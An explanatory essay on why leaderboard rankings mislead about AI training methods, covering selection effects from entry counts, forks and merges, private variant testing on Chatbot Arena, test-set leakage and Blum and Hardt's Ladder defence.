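# How entry counts, selection and unequal tuning distort leaderboard comparisons of AI training methods

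## What a leaderboard score says about a training method

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on a benchmark, which is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Each model combines a starting model, training data, a training method and a good deal of adjustment by the people who built it. Readers often use the ranking to judge which training method works better. Models trained with one method can fill most of the top ten because the method is better, but also because it has more entries than its rival, because teams publish only their best attempts, or because those models had more tuning or computing power.

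### From benchmark to leaderboard

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a benchmark as a curated selection of questions and answers that gives an objective measure of performance. Each question or task in it is called an item. The convention behind benchmarks dates from the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted the Common Task Framework, in which developers train on one part of a dataset and are scored on another. Data that played no role in building a model is called held-out data. Many teams use the three-way split detailed in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2018). They fit the model on a training set, compare versions of it on a development set, and keep a test set for the end. With today's language models, outsiders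 can rarely check which data was held out. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that nobody outside a company can know which public benchmarks it trained on.

A benchmark becomes a leaderboard when someone tests many models on it under one set of rules and publishes the results. The Open LLM Leaderboard, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is almost certainly the largest public leaderboard. When its second version stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025, it held scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks. The models ranged from under 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to over 140 billion. The same public software tested all of them, and according to Kearns, every result became public and permanent once a model was entered.

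Other leaderboards collect entries and scores differently. SWE-bench uses real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. An individual or team enters by filing a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code, and the entry's name typically identifies the "approach", according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026). Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has no fixed problems. Users type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, and the votes produce a rating, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) reports, though selective reporting of commercial models has distorted comparisons there. In early 2026 Hugging Face also began letting benchmarks host their own leaderboards, which collect scores automatically from individual models' pages, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026).

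Each row in such a table is an entry, which gives the score of one model or one system built around a model. Shared grading makes these scores comparable. The same official software graded every SWE-bench entry on the same items, so a gap between two entries cannot come from differences in the items or the grading. The statistical tests in *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) depend on this. Submitters control everything that happens before grading, yet people have still used leaderboards to draw conclusions about methods. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the first Open LLM Leaderboard as a widely used resource for "benchmarking new pretraining or fine-tuning methods".

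### SFT, PPO and DPO

Many disputes about training methods concern post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The model a training method starts from is called its base model. Three methods come up often, and Lambert explains each in full.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the next-word training on carefully chosen questions with good answers. The model learns to imitate the answers, so it now responds to a request instead of just continuing the text.

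Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people choosing which of two answers they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The language model then writes new answers, and training pushes it toward the ones the reward model rates highly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for that last step, and it limits how much the language model changes in each update.

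Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. In its standard form, the model writes no new answers during training, so DPO takes less compute and is simpler to run than reinforcement learning, although several studies found that it performs slightly worse.

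These methods are often stages of one recipe, in which SFT usually comes first and PPO or DPO follows. A model with "DPO" in its name has therefore usually had SFT too, on data not identified in the name.

### The parts of a score

A simple way to think about an entry's score is as a sum:

*score = method + base model + data + tuning + measurement luck*

Each term is a number of percentage points (pp) above or below a common reference level. Tuning covers the settings the team chose and the training run it kept. Measurement luck is the gap between the published score and the average the finished model would score on an unlimited number of similar items. A claim about a training method concerns only the method term, but the leaderboard shows just the total.

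Take two invented entries and a reference level of 60%.

| Part of the score | Entry using method P | Entry using method Q |
|---|---|---|
| Method | +1 | +2 |
| Base model | +8 | +6 |
| Data | +4 | +3 |
| Tuning | +3 | +2 |
| Measurement luck | +2 | +1 |
| Published score | 78 | 74 |

The entry using P scores 78 and the entry using Q scores 74, even though Q is the better method by 1 point. Readers can't tell this from the scores alone.

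On a leaderboard with models of every size, the base model is likely to matter most. Kearns argues that when researchers apply the statistics of human ability testing to leaderboard scores, the main "ability" they extract is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. How much post-training can add depends on the benchmark. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, related the scores of thousands of post-trained models, many sharing a base model, to pretraining computation. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge-heavy test, models fresh from pretraining already came close to the best post-trained ones at the same level of computation. They fell far short on hard mathematics and on following instructions. Knowledge tests are therefore poorly suited to comparing post-training methods, since any method can add little to the score.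 Scores also varied considerably among models with similar pretraining computation, so the base model cannot explain all the differences. It is impossible to tell from these data what else is responsible, because nobody assigned methods to models at random.

Training data is another likely explanation for a difference in scores. Lambert judges that, among DPO and its relatives, the choice of algorithm matters far less than the initial model and the data. He also gives an example of the effect of post-training as a whole. The Allen Institute for AI released a second version of its small model OLMoE Instruct with new post-training and mostly unchanged pretraining, and its average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. However, the 13-point gain came from a combination of data, methods and settings, and the two averages can't be used to work out how much each contributed.

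Tuning is harder to see from outside. A trial is one training run, or one configuration, that a team tries while choosing settings. The tuning budget is the number of trials, or the amount of computation, that the team uses to choose them. DPO's history suggests how much tuning can matter. The method appeared in May 2023, but no influential model was trained with it for months. According to Lambert, the successful models that began to appear that autumn all depended on someone finding a better, lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). Anyone who compared DPO with a well-understood method in the summer of 2023 was therefore probably using poor settings for DPO.

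The sum is a simplification, because a method may help a large base model and do nothing for a small one, or suit one dataset and not another. Its effect then has no single value, and a claim about it has to name the models and data it covers. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and finds that earlier researchers had already objected to comparisons that mixed the effects of several modeling choices, used different amounts of training data or reused the same test set.

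### Three questions that one table seems to answer

A leaderboard is a reasonably good guide for someone who wants to choose the best model to use today. It does not matter to this person whether a model's quality came from the method, the data or a huge base model. They only need to discount the part of the score that came from measurement luck, because it will not carry over to new tasks.

A team about to train its own model needs to know what a method yields on average at a given tuning budget, so the discarded runs matter as much as the published one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times with the same data and settings. They changed only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, which here affected some starting values and the order of the training examples. The scores were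 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. On these figures, a team with money for one run should expect about 73.8, the average. A team that could afford all three and kept the best would publish 76.4 with the same method. Three runs are too few to estimate either number precisely, but the gap between them comes purely from the difference in budget, and a leaderboard that lists only the 76.4 doesn't show it.

Most claims about methods raise the question of what changes if a team swaps the method and leaves everything else alone, which takes an experiment to answer. *SD-Search* (2026), which proposes a way to train models that look things up as they reason, compares its method with two rivals, all retrained on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with five seeds each and otherwise identical settings. SD-Search answered 42.8% of questions exactly right on average and a rival called AutoRefine 40.4%, with a standard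 deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.8 points for each. SD-Search beat AutoRefine on every seed, which is decent evidence for a method effect, at least on a model of that size. The other rival, Thinker, scored 42.9%, effectively a tie with SD-Search. That tie is harder to interpret because, judging by the labels, Thinker started from an instruction-tuned version of the model and the other two from the raw version.

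Experiments like this are rarer than they should be, mainly because of cost. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) say that strong evidence that one algorithm outperforms another ideally requires many trials that vary the data sample, the starting values and the settings. They say this is prohibitively expensive, so researchers draw conclusions from less thorough tests.

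The answers can also differ. A method might do better in a careful comparison that changes only the method, yet still be a bad choice for a team that can run only two trials, if it works only at a few settings. And the best entry to use today may be the best for reasons unrelated to its training method.

### Real variation and measurement noise

Suppose ten teams submit models trained with the same method. The average score is 70% and the best is 73%. The models may truly differ, with a standard deviation of 2 points, because the teams used different base models, data, settings and seeds. If the benchmark measures them perfectly, the winner's true score is 73%, and it will score 73% again on fresh items.

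The published table would look the same if all ten models were equally good, at 70, and the benchmark added random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten would still score about 73, because the largest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. On fresh items, this winner would fall back to 70.

All ten entries share the method, so it explains none of the 3 points, whether they come from real variation or measurement noise. If the variation is real, the score is accurate and the only mistake is to credit the method. Measurement noise makes the score itself too high, so a reader should also adjust it down.

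Scores on actual leaderboards reflect both true differences and measurement errors. If both have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten entries will score about 74.4 on average, and its true level will be about 72.2. Half of its lead over the average is real. For bell-shaped variation, the real share is the variance of the true differences (the standard deviation squared) divided by the total variance. Researchers call the overstatement the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated it on SWE-bench Verified and several other benchmark families, and found a measurable selection advantage in the winning scores.

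Part of the noise comes from the model's answers. Many models generate text partly at random, so the same model can get an item right in one run and wrong in the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes evaluating each of nine models 20 times, changing only the evaluation's random seed. Standard deviations ran from 5 to 15 points. The worst case was AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with only 30 items, where one extra correct answer moves the score by about 3 points. Averaging repeated attempts greatly reduces this noise. In figures for the Olmo 3 models that Lambert reproduces, the same contest had a standard deviation of 0.54 points when each score averaged 32 attempts. But repetition doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of items. A model that happens to suit those 30 problems will have the same advantage in every run, and only testing it on new problems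 would reveal this.

The Greek experiment shows real variation between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept the test items fixed and had the model always take its most probable next word, which removed randomness from the answers. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs therefore came from training, and retesting the worst run would not have raised its score. That run scored about 20 points below the others on logic and failed to give an answer in the requested format 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the others. The usual error margin for a test of that size, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos put at 3.4 points either way, covers only the chance variation from which items are in the test.

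Ordinary significance tests also can't show whether a difference between two models comes from their training methods. Reimers and Gurevych trained 100,000 copies of one neural network on each of seven language tasks, changing only the random seed, and split the copies at random into two groups as if they came from rival methods. They then compared pairs with a test that should give a false positive at most 5% of the time. On the task of finding names in English text, the test reported a significant difference in 31% of pairs. When they first picked the best of 50 runs for each side by development-set score, the figure was still almost 22%. The test was working correctly, since many of those models did differ in quality even though the same method had produced them.

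## Count the entries behind each method

The best of ten models trained with one method usually scores well above that method's average, and the best of four hundred scores higher still. A popular method therefore tends to hold first place on a leaderboard even when it is no better than its rivals. It helps to count all the leaderboard entries that used each method before drawing conclusions from the top ones.

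### How the best score grows with the number of entries

Suppose the scores of a method's entries follow a bell curve, and each entry is independent of the others. The expected best of n, which is the average score of the best among n entries, is then

*expected best of n = mean + SD × c(n)*

where SD is the standard deviation and c(n) depends only on the number of entries. To find c(n), measure scores in standard deviations from the mean, and let Φ(x) be the chance that one entry scores below x. The chance that all n entries score below x is Φ(x) multiplied by itself n times. That gives the probability of every possible best score, and c(n) is the average of those scores:

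*c(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx*

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. The last column of the table uses a mean of 60 and an SD of 3.

| Entries | c(n) | Expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 61.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 64.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 67.5 |
| 400 | 2.97 | 68.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 69.7 |

The growth is slow. Going from 10 entries to 100 adds about 3 points, and the next 900 add only about 2. Hjort (2026), in *Anyone for chess?*, approximates c(n) with the square root of 2 log n. This also grows slowly but is too high for small groups, giving 2.15 for ten entries instead of 1.54.

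Suppose method A has 400 entries and method B has 10, and both have a mean of 60 and an SD of 3. Their expected best scores are 68.9 and 64.6, so A appears to lead by more than 4 points. Since all 410 entries are equally likely to come first, A has a 400/410, or about 98%, chance of taking first place. It also has a 78% chance of filling the top ten.

Even if B is the better method, it may rank below A. If B's mean rises to 62, its expected best is 66.6, which is still 2.3 points below A's, and A still ranks first about 86% of the time. B would need a mean about 4.3 points higher than A's to match A's expected best.

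A larger group tends to have a higher top score even when scores don't follow a bell curve. Ma (2020), in *What gender gap in chess?*, imagines giving random numbers from 1 to 100 to a group of ten people and a group of two. The highest number averages 91.4 in the group of ten and 67.2 in the group of two.

A method's top score depends on how widely its results vary as well as on its number of entries. If two methods each have 100 entries and a mean of 60, but one has an SD of 4 and the other an SD of 3, their expected best scores are 70.0 and 67.5. The less variable method would need about 1,400 entries to match the other's expected best. A team that can train many models and keep the best might reasonably prefer the more variable method, provided the variation reflects real differences between models.

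### Forks and merges

The formula assumes independent entries, but many entries on a public leaderboard are related to each other. A fork is a modified copy of a published model, usually with further fine-tuning. A merge combines the parameters of two or more models. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) studied 2,934 models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard and found that about 60% were fine-tuned or merged versions of other models. More than 140 descended from one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and over half of those were merges.

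Four hundred identical copies of a model give a method only one chance at a high score. Most forks fall somewhere between a copy and a new model, so they count for less than independent entries. If every pair of entries has a correlation of ρ, Hjort's formula multiplies the gain from having many entries by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, A's 400 entries have an expected best of 66.3, about the same as 34 independent entries would have. Real leaderboards contain many model families of different sizes, so a single value of ρ is only a rough guide.

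Tamura and colleagues give some idea of how much models inherit. They predicted each model's answers by averaging those of its close relatives, and the predicted scores correlated with the real ones at 0.52. A neural network that instead used architecture, size and broad model type reached only 0.26. Among the descendants of Qwen2.5-7B, averaging relatives' answers worked much better on a test of multi-step reasoning (0.61) than on a test of instruction following (0.18). Forks may therefore be near-duplicates on one benchmark and fairly distinct on another.

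Related models also share measurement luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, trained families of sibling models and estimated how far their scores would rise and fall together if the benchmark had drawn different items. The typical correlation between siblings was 0.42 to 0.58 in the families that used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but 0.81 among ten DPO variants of one Qwen model. Yang and Chen attribute the higher correlation to preference training changing the model very little. A hundred DPO forks of one model would then offer fewer separate chances at a lucky score than a hundred SFT forks, although one DPO family is weak evidence for a general rule. Yang and Chen calculate that picking the best of 27 siblings should require the same correction for luck as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent models, depending on how similar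 the siblings are.

These correlations are hard to estimate precisely. In one family of five small Qwen models, the correlation was 0.90 across all items pooled but 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. The smaller benchmark had under 9% of the items but produced about 91% of the random variation in that average. When Yang and Chen imagined a different set of subjects in the larger benchmark, the correlation rose to 0.92. Dividing a leaderboard's entry count by a standard factor therefore won't give the true number of independent attempts.

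Merged models also complicate the count, because it may be unclear which method they belong to. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) describes one on the first Open LLM Leaderboard that combines WildMarcoroni-Variant1-7B with WestSeverus-7B-DPO-v2. Judging by the names, only the second parent is a DPO model, so anyone counting DPO entries has to decide whether to include the merged model.

### The chess test

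The best-known test of how group size affects top results comes from chess, where men far outnumber women and hold nearly all the top places. *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?* (Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues, 2009) compared the 100 best German men with the 100 best German women. According to *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology*, a later version of the German database had 123,358 men and 7,789 women, or about 16 men for every woman.

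Bilalić and colleagues fitted one bell curve to all the ratings, ignoring sex. They used it to calculate the expected ratings of the best player, the second best and so on in a group of each size. The difference in group size alone predicted 96% of the actual gap.

Critics objected mainly to the bell curve, which can fit most players well but the strongest ones badly. *Scientific Explanations of the Performance Gender Gap in Chess* (Brancaccio and Gobet, 2023) reviews the dispute; Gobet also co-wrote the 2009 study. Michael Knapp pointed out that the model predicted a rating of 3010 for Germany's strongest player, when no German player was above 2700. Knapp used positions in the rating list instead and estimated that participation explained about 66% of the gap. Blanch applied the same approach to 24 countries and got results from 53% for Russia to 88% for Slovakia. *(Why) are men better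 chess players than women?* (Spillner, 2019) reports that Bruno Wiesend also rejected the approximations in the 2009 study.

Shuffling the actual ratings avoids having to assume that they follow a bell curve. Ma pooled the ratings of 17,899 Indian men and 1,165 Indian women, then repeatedly split them at random into groups of those sizes. The gap between the top players in the two groups averaged 153 points, with a standard deviation of 93. The real gap was 167, so the difference in group size alone could easily produce it. But the test is weak, since a gap twice as large would also have been within two standard deviations of the average.

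The same method gives different answers for other countries. A reply to Ma on chess24 repeated the test for the top 20 chess federations and found that the gap between the best man and the best woman was larger than chance would explain in 16 of them. *Analyzing Gender Gap in Chess* (2023), a blog analysis of more than 100 countries, found that chance could explain the gap in about 92% of them. The two results are fairly easy to reconcile because many of the extra countries probably have few rated women, which makes a real difference hard to detect. The blog also reports that the gap was usually bigger than expected.

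Another explanation from Hjort is that men's ratings vary more. Among active players rated 2100 or higher in January 2026, the standard deviation was 120 points for 14,671 men and 98 for 753 women. However, a lower average among all women would also leave fewer of them far above 2100, so these figures can't establish a difference in spread across all players. Earlier studies disagree. According to Brancaccio and Gobet, one found more variation among men, while another found at least as much among women in every age group.

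Differences in group size clearly explain a large part of the chess gap, but how much remains and why is disputed. For a leaderboard, Ma's version of the test is the safest. It pools the scores, shuffles the method labels many times and measures how large a lead the bigger group gets by chance. Forks of one model should keep the same label in each shuffle, because the test would otherwise treat them as independent.

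### Who chooses which method

Both the formula and the shuffling test assume that models were assigned to methods at random, but in practice people choose which method to use. In chess, the number of entrants and their strength may be linked. A study covered in *Study Reveals New Insights Into Gender Gap In Chess* found a smaller gender gap in starting ratings in parts of the United States where girls made up more of the new players.

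On a leaderboard, strong teams may favor one method, or a method may become popular just as a strong base model appears. In the following invented example, method B is 1 point better than method A on each of two base models, but most of A's entries use the stronger model.

| | Strong base model | Weak base model | Average of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 300 entries, average 70 | 100 entries, average 60 | 67.5 |
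| Method B | 2 entries, average 71 | 8 entries, average 61 | 63.0 |

A's average is 4.5 points higher even though B is better in both columns. No adjustment for the number of entries would fix this.

Differences between base models can easily be that large. In *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (2025), three models fine-tuned on the same data scored 26.7, 32.3 and 37.7 on a test of questions about tables.

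Scores also vary with who contributed the entry. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) split the variation in scores across more than 4,000 Open LLM Leaderboard entries by source. Contributor accounted for about 9%, more than either the model's architecture or a category covering deployment, post-training and tuning decisions. Hardy and colleagues warn that the contributor label also picks up differences in documentation and undisclosed training, so this doesn't prove that some teams are better at training models. It does mean that two methods with different contributors may have different scores for reasons unrelated to the methods.

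Self-selection can also lower a popular method's average score. If the method is easy to use, beginners may submit hundreds of poor models, while a difficult method attracts only specialists.

### Fairer comparisons and their limits

The simplest fix is to compare equal numbers of entries. In the original example, this means drawing 10 of A's 400 entries at random thousands of times and averaging the best score from each draw. A's average best falls from 68.9 to 64.6, the same as B's expected best. If B's mean is 62, B leads by 2 points on average. But B has only one set of ten, and the best of ten varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so a 2-point lead could easily be luck. Equal counts still favor the method with the wider spread, and they don't correct for differences in base models and teams. If there are many forks, it is better to sample families first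 and then pick one entry at random from each, because picking the best of each family would again give an advantage to having more entries.

Another option is to compare medians or an upper quantile such as the 90th percentile, the score that one entry in ten exceeds. Neither rises systematically as entries accumulate. Ma recommends comparing averages for the same reason, and among the Indian players the women's average was slightly higher, at 1466 against 1434. The median suits someone who will train one model, while the 90th percentile better reflects what a skilled or lucky team achieves. In the wide-spread example, both medians are 60, but the 90th percentiles are 65.1 and 63.8. With only ten entries, the 90th percentile depends almost entirely on the top one or two scores, so it is unreliable. Neither measure helps if the methods attracted different teams or base models, and many entries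 from beginners can pull the median down.

Comparing only entries that share a base model accounts for the largest of these differences. Some analyses of the Open LLM Leaderboard do this, but for other purposes. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* controls for the base model across more than 1,500 entries to study how different abilities affect one another. Tamura and colleagues analyzed the Qwen2.5-7B family separately but grouped its models as fine-tuned, merged or other, which doesn't separate DPO from PPO.

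A closer comparison uses a different benchmark, in which models play conversational games. *How Many Parameters Does it Take to Change a Light Bulb?* (2024) compares five models built on Mistral-7B, whose scores range from 6.6 to 23.6. Starling, which was trained with PPO, scored lowest. Three versions of OpenChat, which were trained with a method called C-RLFT, scored 17.1, 18.2 and 23.6. This is too little evidence to blame PPO for Starling's result, because there is only one PPO entry and the teams and data also differed. Even the OpenChat versions, which share a method and a base model, differ by up to 6.5 points.

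Results from one base model may not carry over to another. *Augur* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning recipe and dataset to several models and tested each on the same 50 cases before and after. Accuracy rose by 44 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and fell by 40 points for Qwen3-1.7B.

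## Find the attempts that the leaderboard does not show

A leaderboard shows only some of the attempts behind it, because teams often score many versions of a model and publish one. *Celebrating Community Impact*, a post by LMArena's operators, reports more than 400 public models on the site and more than 300 pre-release model tests. If a method has ten public entries and 200 discarded attempts, it has had 210 chances at a high score, and a comparison that counts only the ten will make the method look better than it is.

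### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Arena turns its users' votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other:

*chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))*

If two models have equal Arena scores, each has a 50% chance of winning a head-to-head vote. A model with a 50-point lead has a 57% chance, and one with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance. Arena chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, so it can compare two models that were never paired in a vote if a chain of shared opponents connects them.

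This works if each published score is an ordinary estimate of a model's strength. It fails under selective disclosure, where a company tests several variants and publishes only the scores it likes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies were able to do this. They collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and prompted the models to identify themselves. (Arena discards votes on battles in which a model reveals its identity, so this shouldn't have affected the rankings.) Many models had code names and did not appear on the public leaderboard. The researchers counted such a model as Meta's if it repeatedly answered that Meta had trained it.

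"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributes 27 private variants on Arena's main leaderboard to Meta before its Llama 4 release, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard. These attributions rely on models' answers about who made them, which are imperfect evidence, and several systems built by Arena's own team identified themselves as ChatGPT. But the crawl probably also missed some variants, since seven of Meta's identified themselves four times or fewer.

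Singh and colleagues could not see how the 27 variants scored, so their count shows that Meta had many chances to pick a winner, but not how many points this gained. The Llama 4 entry also had a separate problem. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that the listed model was a version customized to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the version Meta had released to the public.

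### How many points private testing adds

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulating a family of variants with an average score of 1200. The best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above that average. But a summary box in the same paper reports a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the size of the effect depends on how widely the simulated variants differ, and that Singh and colleagues chose that spread arbitrarily. By the formula for the expected best of n, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a gain of 100 from ten requires about 65. The simulation can't show which standard deviation is realistic.

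Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real site by entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had an error margin of about 20 points either way, so luck easily explains the gap, as LMArena pointed out. They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margins overlap slightly, but the 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so part of it is probably real. One pair from one company is weak evidence about how much variants usually differ.

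LMArena calculates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new users vote. Singh and colleagues explain in an appendix that the two sides' estimates differ so much because the gain depends on how much of the variation between variants is real and how much is measurement noise. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The table applies the formula for the expected best of n to variants that are equally good and to variants that truly differ, where each variant gets 3,000 votes before the choice.

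| 50 private variants | Winner's lead over the average when chosen | Lead after unlimited fresh votes |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 14 points | 0 |
| True standard deviation of 20 points | 47 points | 43 points |

LMArena's figure therefore supports the claim that private testing adds little lasting error to the chosen model's published score. The larger figures from Singh and colleagues support a different claim, that a provider that tests many variants will tend to rank above an equally good provider that tests one. LMArena replies that it is good to help companies find their best model, which is true for people choosing a model to use. But none of the 43 points is evidence for the training method, because all the variants shared it.

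Private tests also give companies data. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also trained a model on three different data mixtures. With no Arena data, it won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed about the same. LMArena notes that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result may not carry over to the live site. The result still suggests that a team can learn what scores well on a leaderboard, and fresh votes from the same kind of users would not correct for that.

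### Arena's rules since 2025

The dispute led to some changes. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated May 27, if more than ten models had been in pre-release testing in parallel, a model's score counted as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes after its release. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and all votes used for the public leaderboard.

By April 2026 the label covered more cases. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) marks a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before its release, until it has enough fresh votes. It doesn't specify how many votes are enough. Providers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing, but they can't stop the test of a public model. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps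 these rules. Neither version requires anyone to publish how many variants were tested privately or what they scored.

The label therefore addresses measurement luck but not the advantage of having many tries. Even the effect of luck may fade slowly. If Arena pools 3,000 votes from before the choice with 2,000 fresh ones, the 14-point lead in the table's first row falls only to about 9. A score based on fresh votes alone would remove that effect at once. This is practical, since Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on July 12, 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward. The log gives no reason for the change.

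### How a fixed test set leaks

Arena gets new votes every day, but most benchmarks reuse the same items, so a team that submits repeatedly can learn about those items from its scores.

Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no items with hidden answers, and someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. Each set scores about 50%, and the luckiest scores about 52.6%. The submitter then keeps every set that scored above 50% and, for each item, takes their most common answer. These sets match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and combining hundreds of them adds up these small advantages. The combined submission would score about 61%, but it would score about 50% on new items because the guesses were random.

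Blum and Hardt (2015) described this attack in *The Ladder* and tested it on a simulated leaderboard modeled on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. The leaderboard scored submissions on 4,000 of 12,000 random labels. The final submission scored far better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

Their remedy, the Ladder, gives the submitter less feedback. The organizer first chooses a step size, say 1 pp, and then handles each submission as follows:

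1. Calculate its score on the hidden answers without revealing it.
2. Compare this with the best score published so far for that team.
3. If the new score is higher by more than the step size, round it to the nearest step and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

If a team's best score is 80%, submissions that score 80.6% and 74% both return "80%". A submission that scores 81.7% returns "82%". The random guesses in the attack would now reveal very little, because almost all would get the same reply.

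With a step of 1 percentage point, a team's score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions it makes. This limits how much the team can learn about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt show that, for k submissions and n items, the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(k/n). The Ladder's error is at most proportional to the cube root of log(kn)/n. With 4,000 items, going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises the limit on the Ladder's error by only about 13%, whereas √k becomes about 32 times larger.

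Choosing the step size in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new submission with the previous best item by item and shows the new score only if the improvement is larger than the standard error of the difference. This test is loose, with roughly a 15% chance of accepting a false improvement, but the error under the attack was still small.

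They then reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, with a few swaps in the top ten. There had been little overfitting in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder does no harm to an honest contest but gives little evidence of how much it helps.

The method assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A bigger limitation for language models is that the answers to many benchmarks are public, so a team can score itself privately as often as it likes, and the organizer has no feedback to restrict.

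### Why the harm is often small

Real competitions usually suffer much less than the attack suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, on which participants see their scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. If participants had adapted to the public items, their private scores would be lower than their public scores.

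In the 34 competitions that used simple accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was mostly within 2 percentage points and about as likely to be negative as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps. One of them didn't split its data randomly, and the other four had very little test data. For example, one had a public test set of 90 items, and another drew all its data from seven people. In the largest competitions, one of which had more than 35,000 submissions, gaps reached only about 1 percentage point among the top 10% of submissions, which had the most opportunity to adapt.

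More detailed tests found larger gaps than chance alone should produce, especially among top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test items to guard against this. Many language model benchmarks are far smaller. AIME 2024, for example, has 30 problems.

A second study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet test, but the models kept almost the same order. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If the newer models had improved mainly by adapting to the old images, their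 gains should have been smaller on the new ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder.

Blum and Hardt offer a possible explanation for such results. If researchers use the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one, and ignore small fluctuations, they are following the Ladder's rule without knowing it.

It also matters whether everyone reuses the test set to the same extent. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. For each of eight architectures per benchmark, they tried 30 configurations and chose the best one on either separate validation data or the test set. They repeated this with 30 data splits. Choosing on the test set raised scores by a small but detectable amount. When they chose this way for every architecture,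 the rankings barely changed.

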